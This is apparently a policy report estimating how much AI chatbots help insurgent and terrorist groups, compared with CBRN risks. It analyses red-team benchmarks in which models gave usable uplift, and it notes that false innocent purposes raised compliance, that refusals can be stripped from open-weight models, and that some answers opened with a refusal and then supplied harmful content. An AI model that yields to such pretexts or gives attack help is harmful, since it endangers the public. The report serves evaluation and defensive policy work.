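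Comparing answers with a web search improves on counting refusals, but the result depends on how good the search was. If the software missed useful pages or refused some searches, the models would seem to add more than they did. The time allowed also matters. Adam Hadley, the charity's director, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, and that AI changes the speed, ease and completeness of the search. An insurgent group that prepares a raid for two weeks can search for much longer than someone who wants an answer in minutes, so it can find more without AI.

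### What the models answered

About a third of the answers gave usable uplift (32 percent, according to DW). The share of models that gave at least one such answer may be different.

The models fully refused 57 percent of the requests. In another 15 percent of cases, they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content. A tester who read only the opening lines would have counted 72 percent as refusals. If none of the full refusals gave any uplift, then the graders found uplift in about three-quarters of the other answers (32 out of every 43).

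Compliance rose from 17 percent to 42 percent when the testers replaced a harmful purpose with an innocent one and left the technical content unchanged. Some increase is reasonable, because many people have legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous subjects. But a model usually cannot check what users tell it about themselves, and someone planning an attack has little reason to be honest, so 42 percent is probably the better estimate of how often a model would comply with a deceptive user's first attempt.

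These percentages do not all measure the same thing. If the testers used the three purposes equally often, and compliance with no stated purpose was between 17 and 42 percent, then average compliance was at most 34 percent. But 43 percent of all answers were not full refusals, so the compliance figures must exclude some of these answers, perhaps those that opened with a refusal.

Results also varied by subject. Models refused about 80 percent of requests on explosives but only about a third of those on edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or acquiring firearms. They complied with about two-thirds of requests on operational security and on planning and operations by AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

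The explosives result weakens the idea that developers protect only against CBRN misuse, since bombs are the main weapon in many conventional attacks. The result for improvised chemical weapons also weakens it, because companies say chemical weapons are among the dangers they take most seriously. Hadley attributes these results to developers building safeguards around the questions they expected. A low refusal rate matters less where the answers give an attacker little help, which may be true of many questions about knives.

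Claude, from Anthropic, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. The two models without refusals and two from the French company Mistral ranked lowest. With only about 90 answers per model, small differences in rank mean little. If a model gave harmful help in 30 percent of its answers, the 95 percent interval would run from about 21 to 39 percent.

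A high rank also means only that a model did better than the others on this easy test. In the US government test that Juelich cites, Claude also produced viable attack plans.

### The October results

Tech Against Terrorism shared a much larger set of results with the press in October 2026. It had tested more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

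| | July pilot | October results |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 27 | More than 130 |
| Requests | About 90 per model | Hundreds |
| Main result | About a third of answers gave usable uplift | Three in five models failed |
| Test applied | Comparison of answers with a web search | A model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, or scored below 90 out of 100 |
| Models without refusals | Complied with 89% and 100% of requests | All failed |

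The July figure of a third is a share of answers, while the October figure of three-fifths is a share of models, so the increase does not show that models became more dangerous between those months. A model could refuse 199 of 200 requests and still fail in October because of the remaining one.

Failing a model for one bad answer makes sense when a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. Under this rule, though, a model is more likely to fail the more questions testers ask. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of giving a complete answer to any one question about mass-casualty attacks. Its chance of failing is about 10 percent if the testers ask 20 such questions and 63 percent if they ask 200.

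The failure rate also depends on how many of the models had lost their refusals. If, hypothetically, 40 of the 130 had and all 40 failed, they would account for about half of the 78 failures, and only 38 of the other 90 models (42 percent) would have failed. Without the real number of such models, readers cannot treat the headline figure as the failure rate of ordinary chatbots.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, provides a clearer comparison because the testers examined it with and without its refusals. Removing them lowered its score from 97 to about 3, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, while the modified version answered them in detail. Meta responded that it evaluates its models for safety and prohibits harmful uses.

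People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, so a refusal score applies to the copy the testers used, but not necessarily to every copy an armed group could run. This limits the value of Falcon3's high rank more than Claude's, since Anthropic can monitor how people use Claude and close their accounts. But removing refusals does not make a model more knowledgeable, and it can make the answers worse. A small, old model that scores 3 will answer almost anything, but an experienced bomb-maker might learn nothing from it.

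The researchers found no evidence that extremist groups were using the models they tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) also reports this. The lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring, because groups that run open-weight models on their own computers leave no record with a provider.

### Graders, models and the publisher

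Tech Against Terrorism did not say in its July announcement whether people or AI models graded the answers, or how often two graders agreed. Agreement matters because "usable" is a judgement. One grader might consider a general list of planning steps usable, while another might call it common sense.

Modest grading errors would not overturn the pilot's main result. If 28 percent of answers really gave uplift, and graders missed a tenth of these and wrongly counted a tenth of the rest as uplift, they would report 32 percent. The October rule is more sensitive to such errors because one wrong grade can fail a model. If graders wrongly marked one harmless answer in 200 as complete and specific, a model that gave 200 harmless answers would have a 63 percent chance of failing unless someone checked the result.

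Other testers have published more about their checks. Revontulet and Factiverse put 208 prompts in Norwegian and English to nine chatbots and collected 5,616 responses, or three per prompt from each chatbot. According to Resilience Media (2026), two AI models independently graded every response against a criterion written for that prompt, so the researchers could see where the graders disagreed. They also recorded cases in which a grader censored itself, which could be a common problem in a test about terrorism.

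Asking each question more than once is also useful, because a model may refuse a request one time and answer it the next. The pilot graded only one response to each prompt, which probably matters little for the average over 2,500 answers but makes the results for any one model less certain.

The choice of models affects the overall figure more. The pilot gave each model about the same weight, although some have far more users than others. The two models without refusals supplied about 7 percent of the answers. If everything they agreed to provide counted as uplift, leaving them out would reduce the overall figure from 32 percent to about 27 percent. That is still a substantial share, so the result does not depend on these two models.

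The pilot also included only four closed models, so it is a limited guide to the services that the Nigerian factions said they used, most of which were closed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, worked with CNN on another test, which concentrated on closed services. Eight of the ten consumer chatbots tested helped testers posing as teenagers plan attacks, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Perplexity helped in every test and Meta AI in 97 percent. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. This test and the pilot used different questions and scoring, but both found large differences between products and placed Claude among the safest.

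Tech Against Terrorism paid for the benchmark itself, so no AI developer could influence the results by funding it. But alarming results could increase demand for the organization's other work. It offers technology companies tailored support, an accreditation called Trustmark and free mentoring. When it published the pilot, it also proposed working with developers to build its list of misuses into their testing.

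The same specialisation is also a reason to take the benchmark seriously, since people who monitor terrorists may write more realistic questions than general safety testers. Outsiders could best judge the effect of the charity's interest by regrading a sample of answers under controlled access, without publishing the dangerous ones.

### From an answer to a more capable group

The benchmark measures whether a model answers and how good its answers are, but not how they affect what a group can do. These can differ widely, as an invented example based on the pilot's rates shows. A group asks 100 questions. The model gives at least some answer to 43, and 32 of those answers are better than a web search. The group's own specialists could have solved 20 of those 32 problems without AI. For another eight, the group lacks the parts or the practised skill to use the advice. The remaining four answers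 change what the group can do.

Those four could still matter a great deal, especially if one of them solves a problem that had stopped every attack. The benchmark cannot identify them, because nobody in it attempts a task. Its baseline is also a competent person with a search engine, which is probably too low for an experienced armourer and may be too high for a fighter who reads little English.

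Hadley has good reason to focus on willingness. He expects that, as models improve, all the leading ones will have knowledge that could help terrorists, so what they agree to share becomes the critical variable. Developers can also test and strengthen safeguards between releases, but they cannot control whether an insurgent group has disciplined fighters. The benchmark is therefore quite well designed for judging a developer's safeguards, but it leaves out most of what determines the number of deaths.

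Tech Against Terrorism calls its pilot results a "deliberately conservative floor". That is right for the models' willingness to answer, because a user who persists, as the Nigerian units did, should get at least as many answers as one who asks once. But the results may not be a floor for real-world uplift, since a group may already know what the model tells it or be unable to act on it.

Single-question tests also leave out the repeated troubleshooting that the Nigerian bomb-makers described. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* describes a benchmark that the organisation is developing with the Christchurch Call Foundation to simulate longer exchanges. As the title indicates, the benchmark concerns radicalisation more than fighting skill.

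### How much concerns tactics, logistics or upkeep

The pilot's headline figure covers help with making weapons or planning mass-casualty attacks. The subjects that Tech Against Terrorism singled out in July include explosives, firearms and operational security, but not small-unit tactics, supply, training or weapons upkeep. The figure therefore does not show that models would give usable uplift in a third of cases when an insurgent commander asks about supply lines. The rate for such questions could well be higher, because they look less dangerous and models may refuse fewer of them. But ordinary manuals also cover these subjects, so the answers might add less.

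Operational security is the subject closest to what the Nigerian factions asked about, but how often models answered requests about it is a poor guide to how much the answers helped. Models in the pilot complied with about two-thirds of these requests, yet former members reported no specific gain from their security questions. Their clearest claims of improvement were about explosives, the subject on which models in the pilot refused most often. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because the factions used older models and asked more than one question.

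Every request in the pilot was for something harmful, even when the stated purpose was innocent. Like the companies' refusal tests, the pilot therefore leaves out everyday questions, such as how to keep a truck running. Hadley emphasises individuals who radicalise on their own more than organisations that direct their members to use AI.

The October pass mark gives particular weight to mass-casualty subjects. Like the severity thresholds in company frameworks, it can therefore miss harm that accumulates. A model could pass even if it helped a group with a hundred small problems of movement, repair and supply.

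## Comparing the expected harm

No benchmark or trial has measured how many deaths AI help would add through conventional violence or CBRN weapons. Simple arithmetic can still show the assumptions needed to rank one above the other, starting with how many people each kind of violence kills now.

### Deaths from terrorism and war

Terrorists killed 5,582 people in 2,944 incidents in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026). That is the lowest total since 2007 and about half the 2015 peak of 10,882. The 2024 total was 7,714 (The Northlines, *Pakistan Tops Global Terror Index Despite Drop in Global Deaths*), so the baseline can change by more than a quarter in one year.

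Wars kill far more people. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (*UCDP*, 2026). To estimate how many of these deaths involved non-state groups, the table leaves out the war between Russia and Ukraine, which killed at least 94,700 people, and killings of civilians by governments, which numbered almost 5,900 (Rustad, *Conflict Trends*, 2026).

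| Category | Deaths in 2025 | Deaths involving non-state groups |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting with a government on at least one side | 153,600 | At most 58,900 |
| Fighting between non-state groups | 14,500 | 14,500 |
| One-sided violence against civilians | 76,500 | 70,600 |
| Total | 244,600 | At most 144,000 |

Insurgents caused well below 144,000 deaths, because that figure still includes several smaller wars between states and everyone whom governments killed while fighting armed groups. The war between Israel and Hamas alone accounts for 14,400 deaths, according to *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026). The Uppsala data probably include some of the terrorism deaths too, so adding the two counts would be a mistake.

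The year was also exceptional. Rustad notes that one-sided violence killed 14,200 people in 2024, compared with 76,500 a year later. The increase came mainly from Sudan, where paramilitary forces massacred civilians after capturing the city of El Fasher. Using the 2024 figure for one-sided violence lowers the ceiling from 144,000 to 87,600.

### Deaths from past CBRN terrorism

The record for CBRN terrorism is much smaller. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) covers 565 events between 1990 and 2020 in which non-state actors used such weapons, or planned or threatened to. The events killed 980 people, about 32 a year. Nearly all the deaths involved chemicals, while 19 involved biological agents. Radiological and nuclear events killed nobody.

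In the best-known attack, members of Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Sources give 12, 13 or 14 deaths, mainly because they date from different years. Court documents listed 12 victims, and the police raised the total to 13 after a survey in 2010, according to UPI (2010). The Japan Times (2020) reported that a fourteenth victim died in March 2020 after 25 years with severe brain damage. Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* gives the current figure of 14 deaths, along with more than 6,000 injuries. The difference between these counts hardly affects the total of 980.

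*Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* (Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower count of 44 deaths from 353 chemical incidents. This figure needs more caution because the paper's own table lists a single incident with 200 deaths. The paper also gives the death toll of the Tokyo attack as 7, which was the original toll of the cult's earlier sarin attack in the city of Matsumoto.

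Terrorists killed more than five times as many people in 2025 as CBRN terrorism killed in 31 years. But the relevant harm is the number of deaths AI would add, and the historical record may be a poor guide to that.

### Two formulas

For conventional violence, the extra deaths per year are B × s × u:

- B is the baseline, the number of deaths a year without AI advice.
- s is the share of that violence which advice affects.
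- u is the proportional rise in the lethality of that share, counting additional attacks as well as deadlier ones.

For a mass-casualty attack, the expected extra deaths per year are Δp × N, where Δp is the amount AI adds to the yearly probability of an attack and N is the number of people the attack would kill.

Suppose B is 8,000, s is 0.25 and u is 0.10. Advice then affects violence that kills 2,000 people a year and makes it 10 percent deadlier, which adds 200 deaths a year. AI would add the same expected number of deaths by raising the yearly probability of an attack that kills one million people by 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. For an attack that kills 10,000, the probability would have to rise by 0.02, or 1 in 50.

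The next table keeps the same s and u but uses the real baselines. The last two columns give the increase in yearly probability at which CBRN uplift would cause as many expected deaths as conventional uplift.

| Baseline | B | Extra conventional deaths a year | Matching Δp if N is 1 million | Matching Δp if N is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, 2025 | 5,582 | 140 | 0.014% | 1.4% |
| Terrorism, 2015 | 10,882 | 272 | 0.027% | 2.7% |
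| Conflict ceiling, with 2024's one-sided violence | 87,600 | 2,190 | 0.22% | 22% |
| Conflict ceiling, 2025 | 144,000 | 3,600 | 0.36% | 36% |

CBRN uplift is the greater harm on every row if AI adds more than 0.36 percentage points to the yearly chance of a million-death attack, and conventional uplift is greater on every row if AI adds less than 0.014 points. Between these values, which harm is greater depends on whether the baseline is terrorism or war. War is closer to the right baseline for a study of insurgent groups, but the true figure is lower than either ceiling.

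#### How much the inputs could vary

The Nigerian case gives a rough idea of s. ISWAP and Boko Haram caused 80 percent of the 750 terrorism deaths in Nigeria in 2025, according to Vision of Humanity. That is about 600 people, or 11 percent of terrorism deaths worldwide. If no other group used AI in this way, s could hardly exceed 0.11, even if AI advice affected every attack these two groups made in Nigeria. With u at 0.10, AI would add about 60 deaths a year. Other groups probably do use it, so s could be higher, but 0.25 already assumes that this use has spread considerably beyond these two groups.

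The value of u is harder to estimate. The trials with novices and military staff did not measure lethality, and their results ranged from no detectable benefit to large gains in accuracy or speed. For some groups u could be negative, since bad advice can get fighters killed or waste a chance to attack.

Suppose s is between 0.05 and 0.5, and u is between 0.01 and 0.30. With the 2025 terrorism baseline, the extra deaths would range from 3 to about 840 a year. With the 2025 conflict ceiling, they would range from 72 to 21,600. The highest estimate is more than 7,000 times the lowest. Uncertainty about u widens that range the most, followed closely by the choice of baseline.

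### Attempts, successes and severity

Kempkey and colleagues use a different breakdown for catastrophic terrorism, multiplying the rate of attempts by the share that succeed and by the severity of a successful attack. They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise the first two, but that greater severity is only "a realistic possibility" because attackers still face physical barriers. These judgements give only the direction of each change, so they cannot provide a value for Δp.

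The breakdown is still useful because it shows how small gains multiply. If AI helps an insurgent group attack 3 percent more often, succeed in 3 percent more of its attempts and kill 3 percent more people in each success, total deaths rise by about 9 percent. A u of 0.10 therefore does not require a large improvement in any of the three. But if a group lacks the fighters or ammunition for more attacks, the rate of attempts won't rise and much of the gain disappears.

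The same multiplication applies to CBRN attacks. Suppose someone attempts an attack that would kill a million people once every five years, and each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. The yearly probability of a successful attack is 0.0002. If AI doubles both the rate of attempts and the chance of success, the probability rises to 0.0008, so Δp is 0.0006 and the expected extra deaths are 600 a year. If AI also makes the attack 50 percent deadlier, the expected extra deaths rise to 1,000 a year. The simpler formula leaves out this last increase because it keeps N fixed.

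### Why past averages mislead

The average of 32 CBRN deaths a year is an unsafe basis for estimating how much harm AI could add. If AI doubled that average, it would add 32 deaths, fewer than any of the estimates in the table above. But the severity of attacks is heavy-tailed, which means that most attacks are small and very large ones are still common enough to account for much of the total harm. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

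The computer scientist Aaron Clauset and his colleagues found that the deadlier terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls by a constant factor each time severity is multiplied by ten. In their data, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 10. In 2013, Clauset and Ryan Woodard estimated that there had been an 11 to 35 percent chance of at least one attack as deadly as September 11 since 1968. They got similar results from data that stopped in 1998. An analyst who looked only at the average attack before 2001 would have considered such an event almost impossible.

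If this pattern held at every size, then of 1,000 attacks that each killed at least 10 people, about 40 would kill at least 100 and one or two would kill at least 1,000. The chance that any of them killed 10,000 or more would be only about 6 percent, but over a very long period, attacks of that size would cause about 6 percent of all the deaths. Most records of 1,000 attacks would therefore include no attack that large and would understate the long-run average number of deaths per attack.

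The problem is worse for CBRN weapons because there is so little data. Suppose the true chance of a million-death attack had been 1 in 1,000 every year. The expected number of deaths would have been 1,000 a year, but there would still have been a 97 percent chance of no such attack in 31 years, which is what the database shows. Statistically, 31 years without an attack can rule out only yearly probabilities above about 9 percent. Nearly all of those years also came before AI could have helped anyone carry one out.

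Heavy tails do not prove that the danger is large. Multiplying a million deaths by an invented probability can give almost any answer. An annual probability of 0.1 percent gives 1,000 expected deaths a year, and 0.001 percent gives 10. Anyone arguing for a high Δp has to explain which bottleneck AI removes and why the remaining ones would not stop the attacker. Aum Shinrikyo had many scientists and engineers among its members, but its Tokyo attack killed only 14 people.

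Expert surveys are one alternative to the historical record. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts put the chance of AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks causing a catastrophe at more than 10 percent, even with practical countermeasures in place. Ten percent over five years is about 2.1 percent a year, so if every such catastrophe killed a million people, the expected toll would be about 21,000 deaths a year, close to the highest estimate for conventional violence.

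The survey does not support that reading. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and a cyberattack might cause losses that large without killing anyone. The category also includes autonomous weapons and explosives, so some of the probability comes from conventional violence. The experts also gave all 24 risks a chance above 5 percent, which suggests that they may have been reluctant to choose very small numbers. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies.

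Conventional violence also has a heavy tail. The September 11 attackers used no CBRN materials, and the massacres in Sudan helped raise deaths from one-sided violence more than fivefold in a year. B × s × u scales up a typical year, so it would miss most of the harm if AI advice made such extreme episodes more likely.

### What the formulas leave out

#### Territory and the length of wars

An insurgent group that fights better may capture a town, and the deaths that follow may greatly outnumber those in the battle. Fighting between Sudan's army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces killed 12,200 people in 2025, according to Bartlett, but the paramilitaries killed tens of thousands of civilians in El Fasher after they took the city. These figures show that advice that helped a brutal group win one important battle could do far more harm than a 10 percent rise in lethality, though they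 are not evidence about AI.

Better tactics can also prolong a war. Vision of Humanity suggests that a smaller force with AI advice may be harder to wear down than a larger, less disciplined one. If a war that kills 2,000 people a year lasts one year longer, it causes 2,000 more deaths even if no attack becomes deadlier. Better tactics could also shorten a war, since a rebel group that becomes much stronger may win sooner, as HTS did in Syria.

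Counting only deaths also leaves out injuries, hunger and displacement. These harms could be very large in a long insurgency, but a pandemic would cause many of them too, so leaving them out does not clearly favour either side of the comparison.

#### Defenders and governments

Armies and police adapt to insurgents' methods. According to CSIS, the British developed ways to inspect and disarm the Provisional IRA's homemade bombs remotely. Governments can also use AI, for example to notice suspicious purchases or connect scattered records. Suppose AI makes insurgents' attacks 10 percent deadlier, but better defences then reduce deaths by 8 percent. The net rise is 1.2 percent, which on the 2025 terrorism baseline means 17 extra deaths a year instead of 140.

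Defenders may not keep up everywhere. A government with few analysts and poor records may gain less from AI than a capable police force, and many insurgencies take place under such governments. Helping governments with AI also doesn't always save lives. Governments killed almost 5,900 civilians in one-sided violence in 2025, more than the number of terrorism victims that year. CSIS also warns that AI surveillance can flag innocent people and that officials may trust its results too much.

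#### From ordinary weapons to CBRN

The formulas treat the two kinds of uplift as separate, but a group that succeeds with ordinary weapons may gain money, territory and specialists that it could use to seek CBRN weapons. Tin and colleagues note that in early 2017 the Islamic State, which was already using commercial drones against its enemies, began to show interest in chemical or biological attacks by drone. Kempkey and colleagues expect skills from war zones to raise the success rate of catastrophic attacks but not the number of attempts.

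If better conventional fighting added even 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a million-death attack, the expected toll would be 100 deaths a year, compared with 140 from the direct effect on terrorism. But insurgents may not want weapons that could kill so many people. According to CSIS, most terrorist organisations have shown limited interest in mass-casualty biological attacks, partly because they do not want to kill their own supporters. CSIS worries more about cults and nihilistic individuals, who could form such ambitions whether or not an insurgency succeeds.

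### The argument about attention

Sceptics object that time and money spent on the threat of AI-enabled terrorism cannot go to other work, such as ordinary counterterrorism or defence against cyberattacks. They add that exaggerated fear also causes harm. For example, concern that terrorists might obtain weapons of mass destruction was one of the main justifications for the invasion of Iraq in 2003.

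This objection holds only if the people and money can be moved to other work and would prevent more harm there. Money is fairly easy to move, but a specialist in jihadist groups cannot readily replace a network engineer. The sceptics also need u to be low or the available countermeasures to be weak. Their warning about speculation applies more to AI-assisted CBRN attacks, which nobody has carried out, than to the Nigerian factions' use of chatbots, though nobody has measured the effect of that use.

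CSIS expects the effects of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Cumulative effects could justify more attention if small gains last, spread to many groups and outpace defenders' gains. If AI made the affected quarter of terrorism 2 percent deadlier each year, compounding from the 2025 baseline, there would be 28 extra deaths in the first year, 306 in the tenth and about 1,600 over the decade. If defenders cancelled half of each year's gain, the total would be about 800.

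One common standard, which Saeri and colleagues cite, is to match the effort spent on a threat to its expected harm. Under some conditions this leads to the same allocation as putting the next unit of effort where it prevents the most deaths, a rule that tends to favour neglected problems.

In an invented example, CBRN uplift causes 2,000 expected deaths a year and receives 98 percent of testers' effort, while conventional uplift causes 200 and receives 2 percent. Each doubling of effort on either problem prevents 5 percent of its deaths. Moving one percentage point of effort from CBRN to conventional uplift would then prevent about 6 deaths from conventional uplift and allow about 1.5 more from CBRN uplift. Further moves would continue to reduce total deaths until conventional uplift received about 9 percent of the effort, which is also its share of the expected deaths.

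This result depends on the two problems being equally easy to reduce, but safeguards might achieve less against conventional uplift. If each doubling of effort prevented only 1 percent of the conventional deaths, moving one point would prevent about 1.2 deaths but allow about 1.5 others. The existing 2 percent would then be about right, even though conventional uplift caused 9 percent of the harm.

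## Proposals for testing and safeguards

Extra effort on conventional violence saves lives only if there are useful things for companies and governments to do. Most published proposals are for AI developers to test for more kinds of harm or against more realistic attackers. Others concern the police, intelligence agencies and courts. A few of the proposed measures would work even against a group that runs a model on its own computers.

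### What developers could test

Brobst wants developers to give conventional threats about as much weight as CBRN threats. In Breaking Defense, he says they would have to hire experts in terrorism and conventional weapons, and assess risks by their probability as well as their size. Developers would pay for this, and he argues they have a commercial reason to do so, because a major AI-enabled attack could bring heavy-handed regulation, such as compulsory data collection or limits on distributing models. The closest real case is the Nigerian factions' use of chatbots to understand captured equipment.

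Two risks can be similarly important without needing the same budget. In the earlier invented example, the best split gave conventional uplift about 9 percent of the effort. A few specialists might be enough to find out whether it deserves more.

Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to test for terrorist misuse as a separate category, instead of assuming that cyber and CBRN reviews cover it. He would score a model's willingness to help separately from the uplift it gives, because the two problems need different remedies. Terrorism specialists would build and publish the tests. His charity paid for its own pilot, but developers would presumably bear much of the cost of testing every release.

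The pilot supports him in one respect, because refusal rates varied widely between subjects and a single score for harmful content would hide that. But a terrorism category could still consist mostly of tests about bombs and mass-casualty plots. To cover what insurgents ask about, it would need separate tests for supply, training and weapons upkeep.

*Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (Czerwinsky and Macdonald, 2026) proposes tailoring tests to each type of violent actor, because jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and nihilists use the same AI capabilities differently. It also recommends that developers report these tests in system cards. Heath recommends regular testing with outside experts. He wants governments to fund permanent posts in bodies such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, so that the work does not depend on temporary legislation.

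Juelich wants tests against "trained groups that share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back", according to HSToday. A team of testers might play the attackers, working for weeks and pooling what it learned. The test would mainly measure how soon the provider noticed the team and whether it found all the accounts. This would cost developers much more than sending a list of questions, but the team would resemble the Nigerian AI units far more closely.

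The covert test of four leading chatbots by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also supports her. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions, were active on every platform. Each platform still produced a viable attack plan in less than 12 hours, so a tester who stopped at the first refusal might have passed all four.

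The same test is weaker evidence of uplift. GAO says that the information was not new but that AI assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months. It reports no comparison team working without AI, so the time saved is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Why conventional advice is hard to block

Brobst's third proposal, which he considers the most important, is to strengthen safeguards around conventional weapons, particularly when users ask a model to translate technical manuals or design replacement parts. He argues that easier access makes people more likely to use information, even if they could have found it elsewhere.

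Many people have good reasons to ask such questions. A soldier may need the manual for equipment that an ally has donated. Aid workers plan convoys over bad roads, and mechanics repair old military trucks. A historian may ask why a raid failed, and a game designer may ask how a small force would defend a village. It is often impossible to tell these people from an insurgent by the wording of their questions alone.

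People resisting a repressive government are a harder case, because some of them, like Myanmar's volunteers, are insurgents. A company that refuses to help any armed group favours the government in power, but one that makes exceptions has to decide which rebellions are just.

Even a good filter will flag mostly innocent users when malicious ones are rare. Suppose 10 of every million users are malicious, and a filter catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 9 malicious users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than 1 in 1,000 flagged users would be malicious. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged user would need about 42 working weeks to check them all.

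For half of the flagged users to be malicious, the filter could wrongly flag only about 1 in 111,000 innocent users. No filter is likely to be that accurate on questions about trucks and fuel. Brobst's narrower target is more practical because far fewer people need the manual for a heavy machine gun. But translation software existed long before chatbots, so the uplift from having a chatbot translate a manual may be small too.

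The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Refusing one answer to each of ten thousand people is a nuisance to them, but closing their accounts or giving their names to the police does much greater harm.

### Answers, accounts, regions and intelligence

| Measure | What the provider examines | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-level refusal | One request | Narrow subjects with few legitimate users, such as bomb design | It misses innocent-looking questions, and users can try again |
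| Account-level detection | Requests, payments and linked accounts over time | Groups that send many questions through a few accounts | It requires monitoring of innocent people |
| Regional access rules | Where the user appears to be | Users who do not hide their location | They cut off civilians in conflict zones |
| Intelligence sharing | Signs that other companies or agencies have linked to a group | Groups that somebody is already watching | It is slow, and one mistake can spread to many companies |

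Account-level detection suits the Nigerian case better than refusal. A question about jumping a motorcycle over a gap is unremarkable on its own, but it becomes suspicious when the same account also asks about captured weapons, explosives and a failed raid. The factions routinely sent questions through dedicated units, which would have made this pattern easier to see.

Checking flagged users a second time removes far more false alarms if the second check relies on different evidence. Suppose the second check, like the first, catches 90 percent of malicious users and wrongly flags 1 percent of innocent ones. About 8 malicious and 100 innocent users would remain flagged, so about 1 flagged user in 13 would be malicious. But a military historian who triggers the first check will probably trigger the second for the same reason. If the second check wrongly flagged 20 percent of the remaining innocent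 users, about 2,000 of them would still be flagged, and only about 1 flagged user in 250 would be malicious.

Intelligence helps by narrowing the search. Suppose payment records and agency reports point to 1,000 accounts, 5 of which belong to an insurgent group. The original filter would flag 4 or 5 of those 5 accounts and about 10 others, so almost a third of the flagged users would be malicious. This approach cannot, however, find anyone outside the 1,000 accounts.

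Regional rules would probably have done little in Nigeria. Chow reports that the trainers' laptops had VPN software, which can disguise a user's location. Contacts abroad also helped with the subscriptions. A rule that blocked northeast Nigeria might have mostly affected the doctors, mechanics and soldiers there.

Sharing information could also make it harder for a banned group to move to another provider. Czerwinsky and Macdonald want AI companies and social media platforms to exchange information routinely, with a way for outside researchers to contribute. They point to two existing channels. In early 2026, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism set up a group for sharing signals of threats. The Frontier Model Forum already brings leading AI developers together, though it does not specialise in terrorism. Heath would extend the Global Internet Forum's work from known images to patterns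 of misuse, with a team that checks each report before passing it on.

### A centre for sharing secrets

These channels cannot handle classified intelligence. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where officials and company staff with security clearances would share and analyse information about threats. The centre would also run classified tests of models and give companies a regular way to report suspicious behaviour. Government and industry would share the costs, and companies would lend staff. Protection from some legal liability could encourage companies to take part.

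Such a centre could use evidence like Juelich's interviews. She has former members' recollections, providers may hold the factions' conversations, and intelligence agencies may know who the trainers were. Hersman told the Washington Examiner that this kind of research is imperfect alone but could become "incredibly valuable" in combination.

The centre might not help with insurgents soon, because Hersman wants it to work on CBRN threats first, starting with biology. It also faces legal obstacles. Competition law can discourage rival companies from pooling information, and export controls can make it risky for a company to share what its model revealed about weapons. Hersman says a formal body with clear rules would reduce both problems, though Congress might have to change some export rules.

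Its membership would be limited too. Hersman expects only a few US citizens to get clearance, so many employees of AI companies could not take part. The Nigerian factions also named DeepSeek, a Chinese service that would presumably not be a member. Chow notes that the Nigerian findings prompted calls for joint US-Chinese action, but the two governments are unlikely to share their most sensitive intelligence.

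#### Privacy and civil liberties

Brobst's second proposal raises the most serious privacy concern. He wants companies to work with police and intelligence agencies to identify accounts used for illicit purposes, even if no conversation clearly breaks the rules. This could have exposed a commander who asked only harmless-looking questions, but it could also put a journalist or an exiled dissident under investigation for a set of lawful questions.

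CSIS warns that a high risk score proves little because terrorism is rare and hard to predict, and that poorly designed systems can increase discrimination. Governments may also accept weaker evidence against foreigners than against their own citizens. A system built for counterterrorism could later become a tool for political surveillance.

In reply, Hersman proposes limiting what the centre receives. Companies would report suspicious patterns, dangerous answers and weaknesses in their models, but not identifiable user logs. Firewalls would stop officials from using the information to punish companies or pursue criminal cases. CSIS also proposes independent audits and judicial review for counterterrorism systems.

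These limits protect users, but they prevent the centre from doing what Brobst wants. If a company sees signs that a particular person is preparing an attack, someone has to learn who that person is. A separate channel could allow this, with a human reviewer at the company and a court order required except in emergencies. It would also need rules about which governments can use it. Otherwise a government at war with its own people could ask for the names of its opponents.

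### An uplift trial on harmless tasks

A realistic trial of insurgent skills would teach volunteers to fight. Researchers could instead use harmless tasks that require some of the same abilities. The table outlines a trial with two such tasks, using illustrative numbers throughout.

| | Vehicle repair | Relief convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Get an unfamiliar truck running with a manual in a language neither person reads | Plan a delivery of supplies, then drive it on a closed course where roads and needs change |
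| Participants | 300 pairs, half of them trained mechanics | 120 teams of six, half with logistics experience |
| Baseline | The manual, web search and translation software | Maps, web search and published guides |
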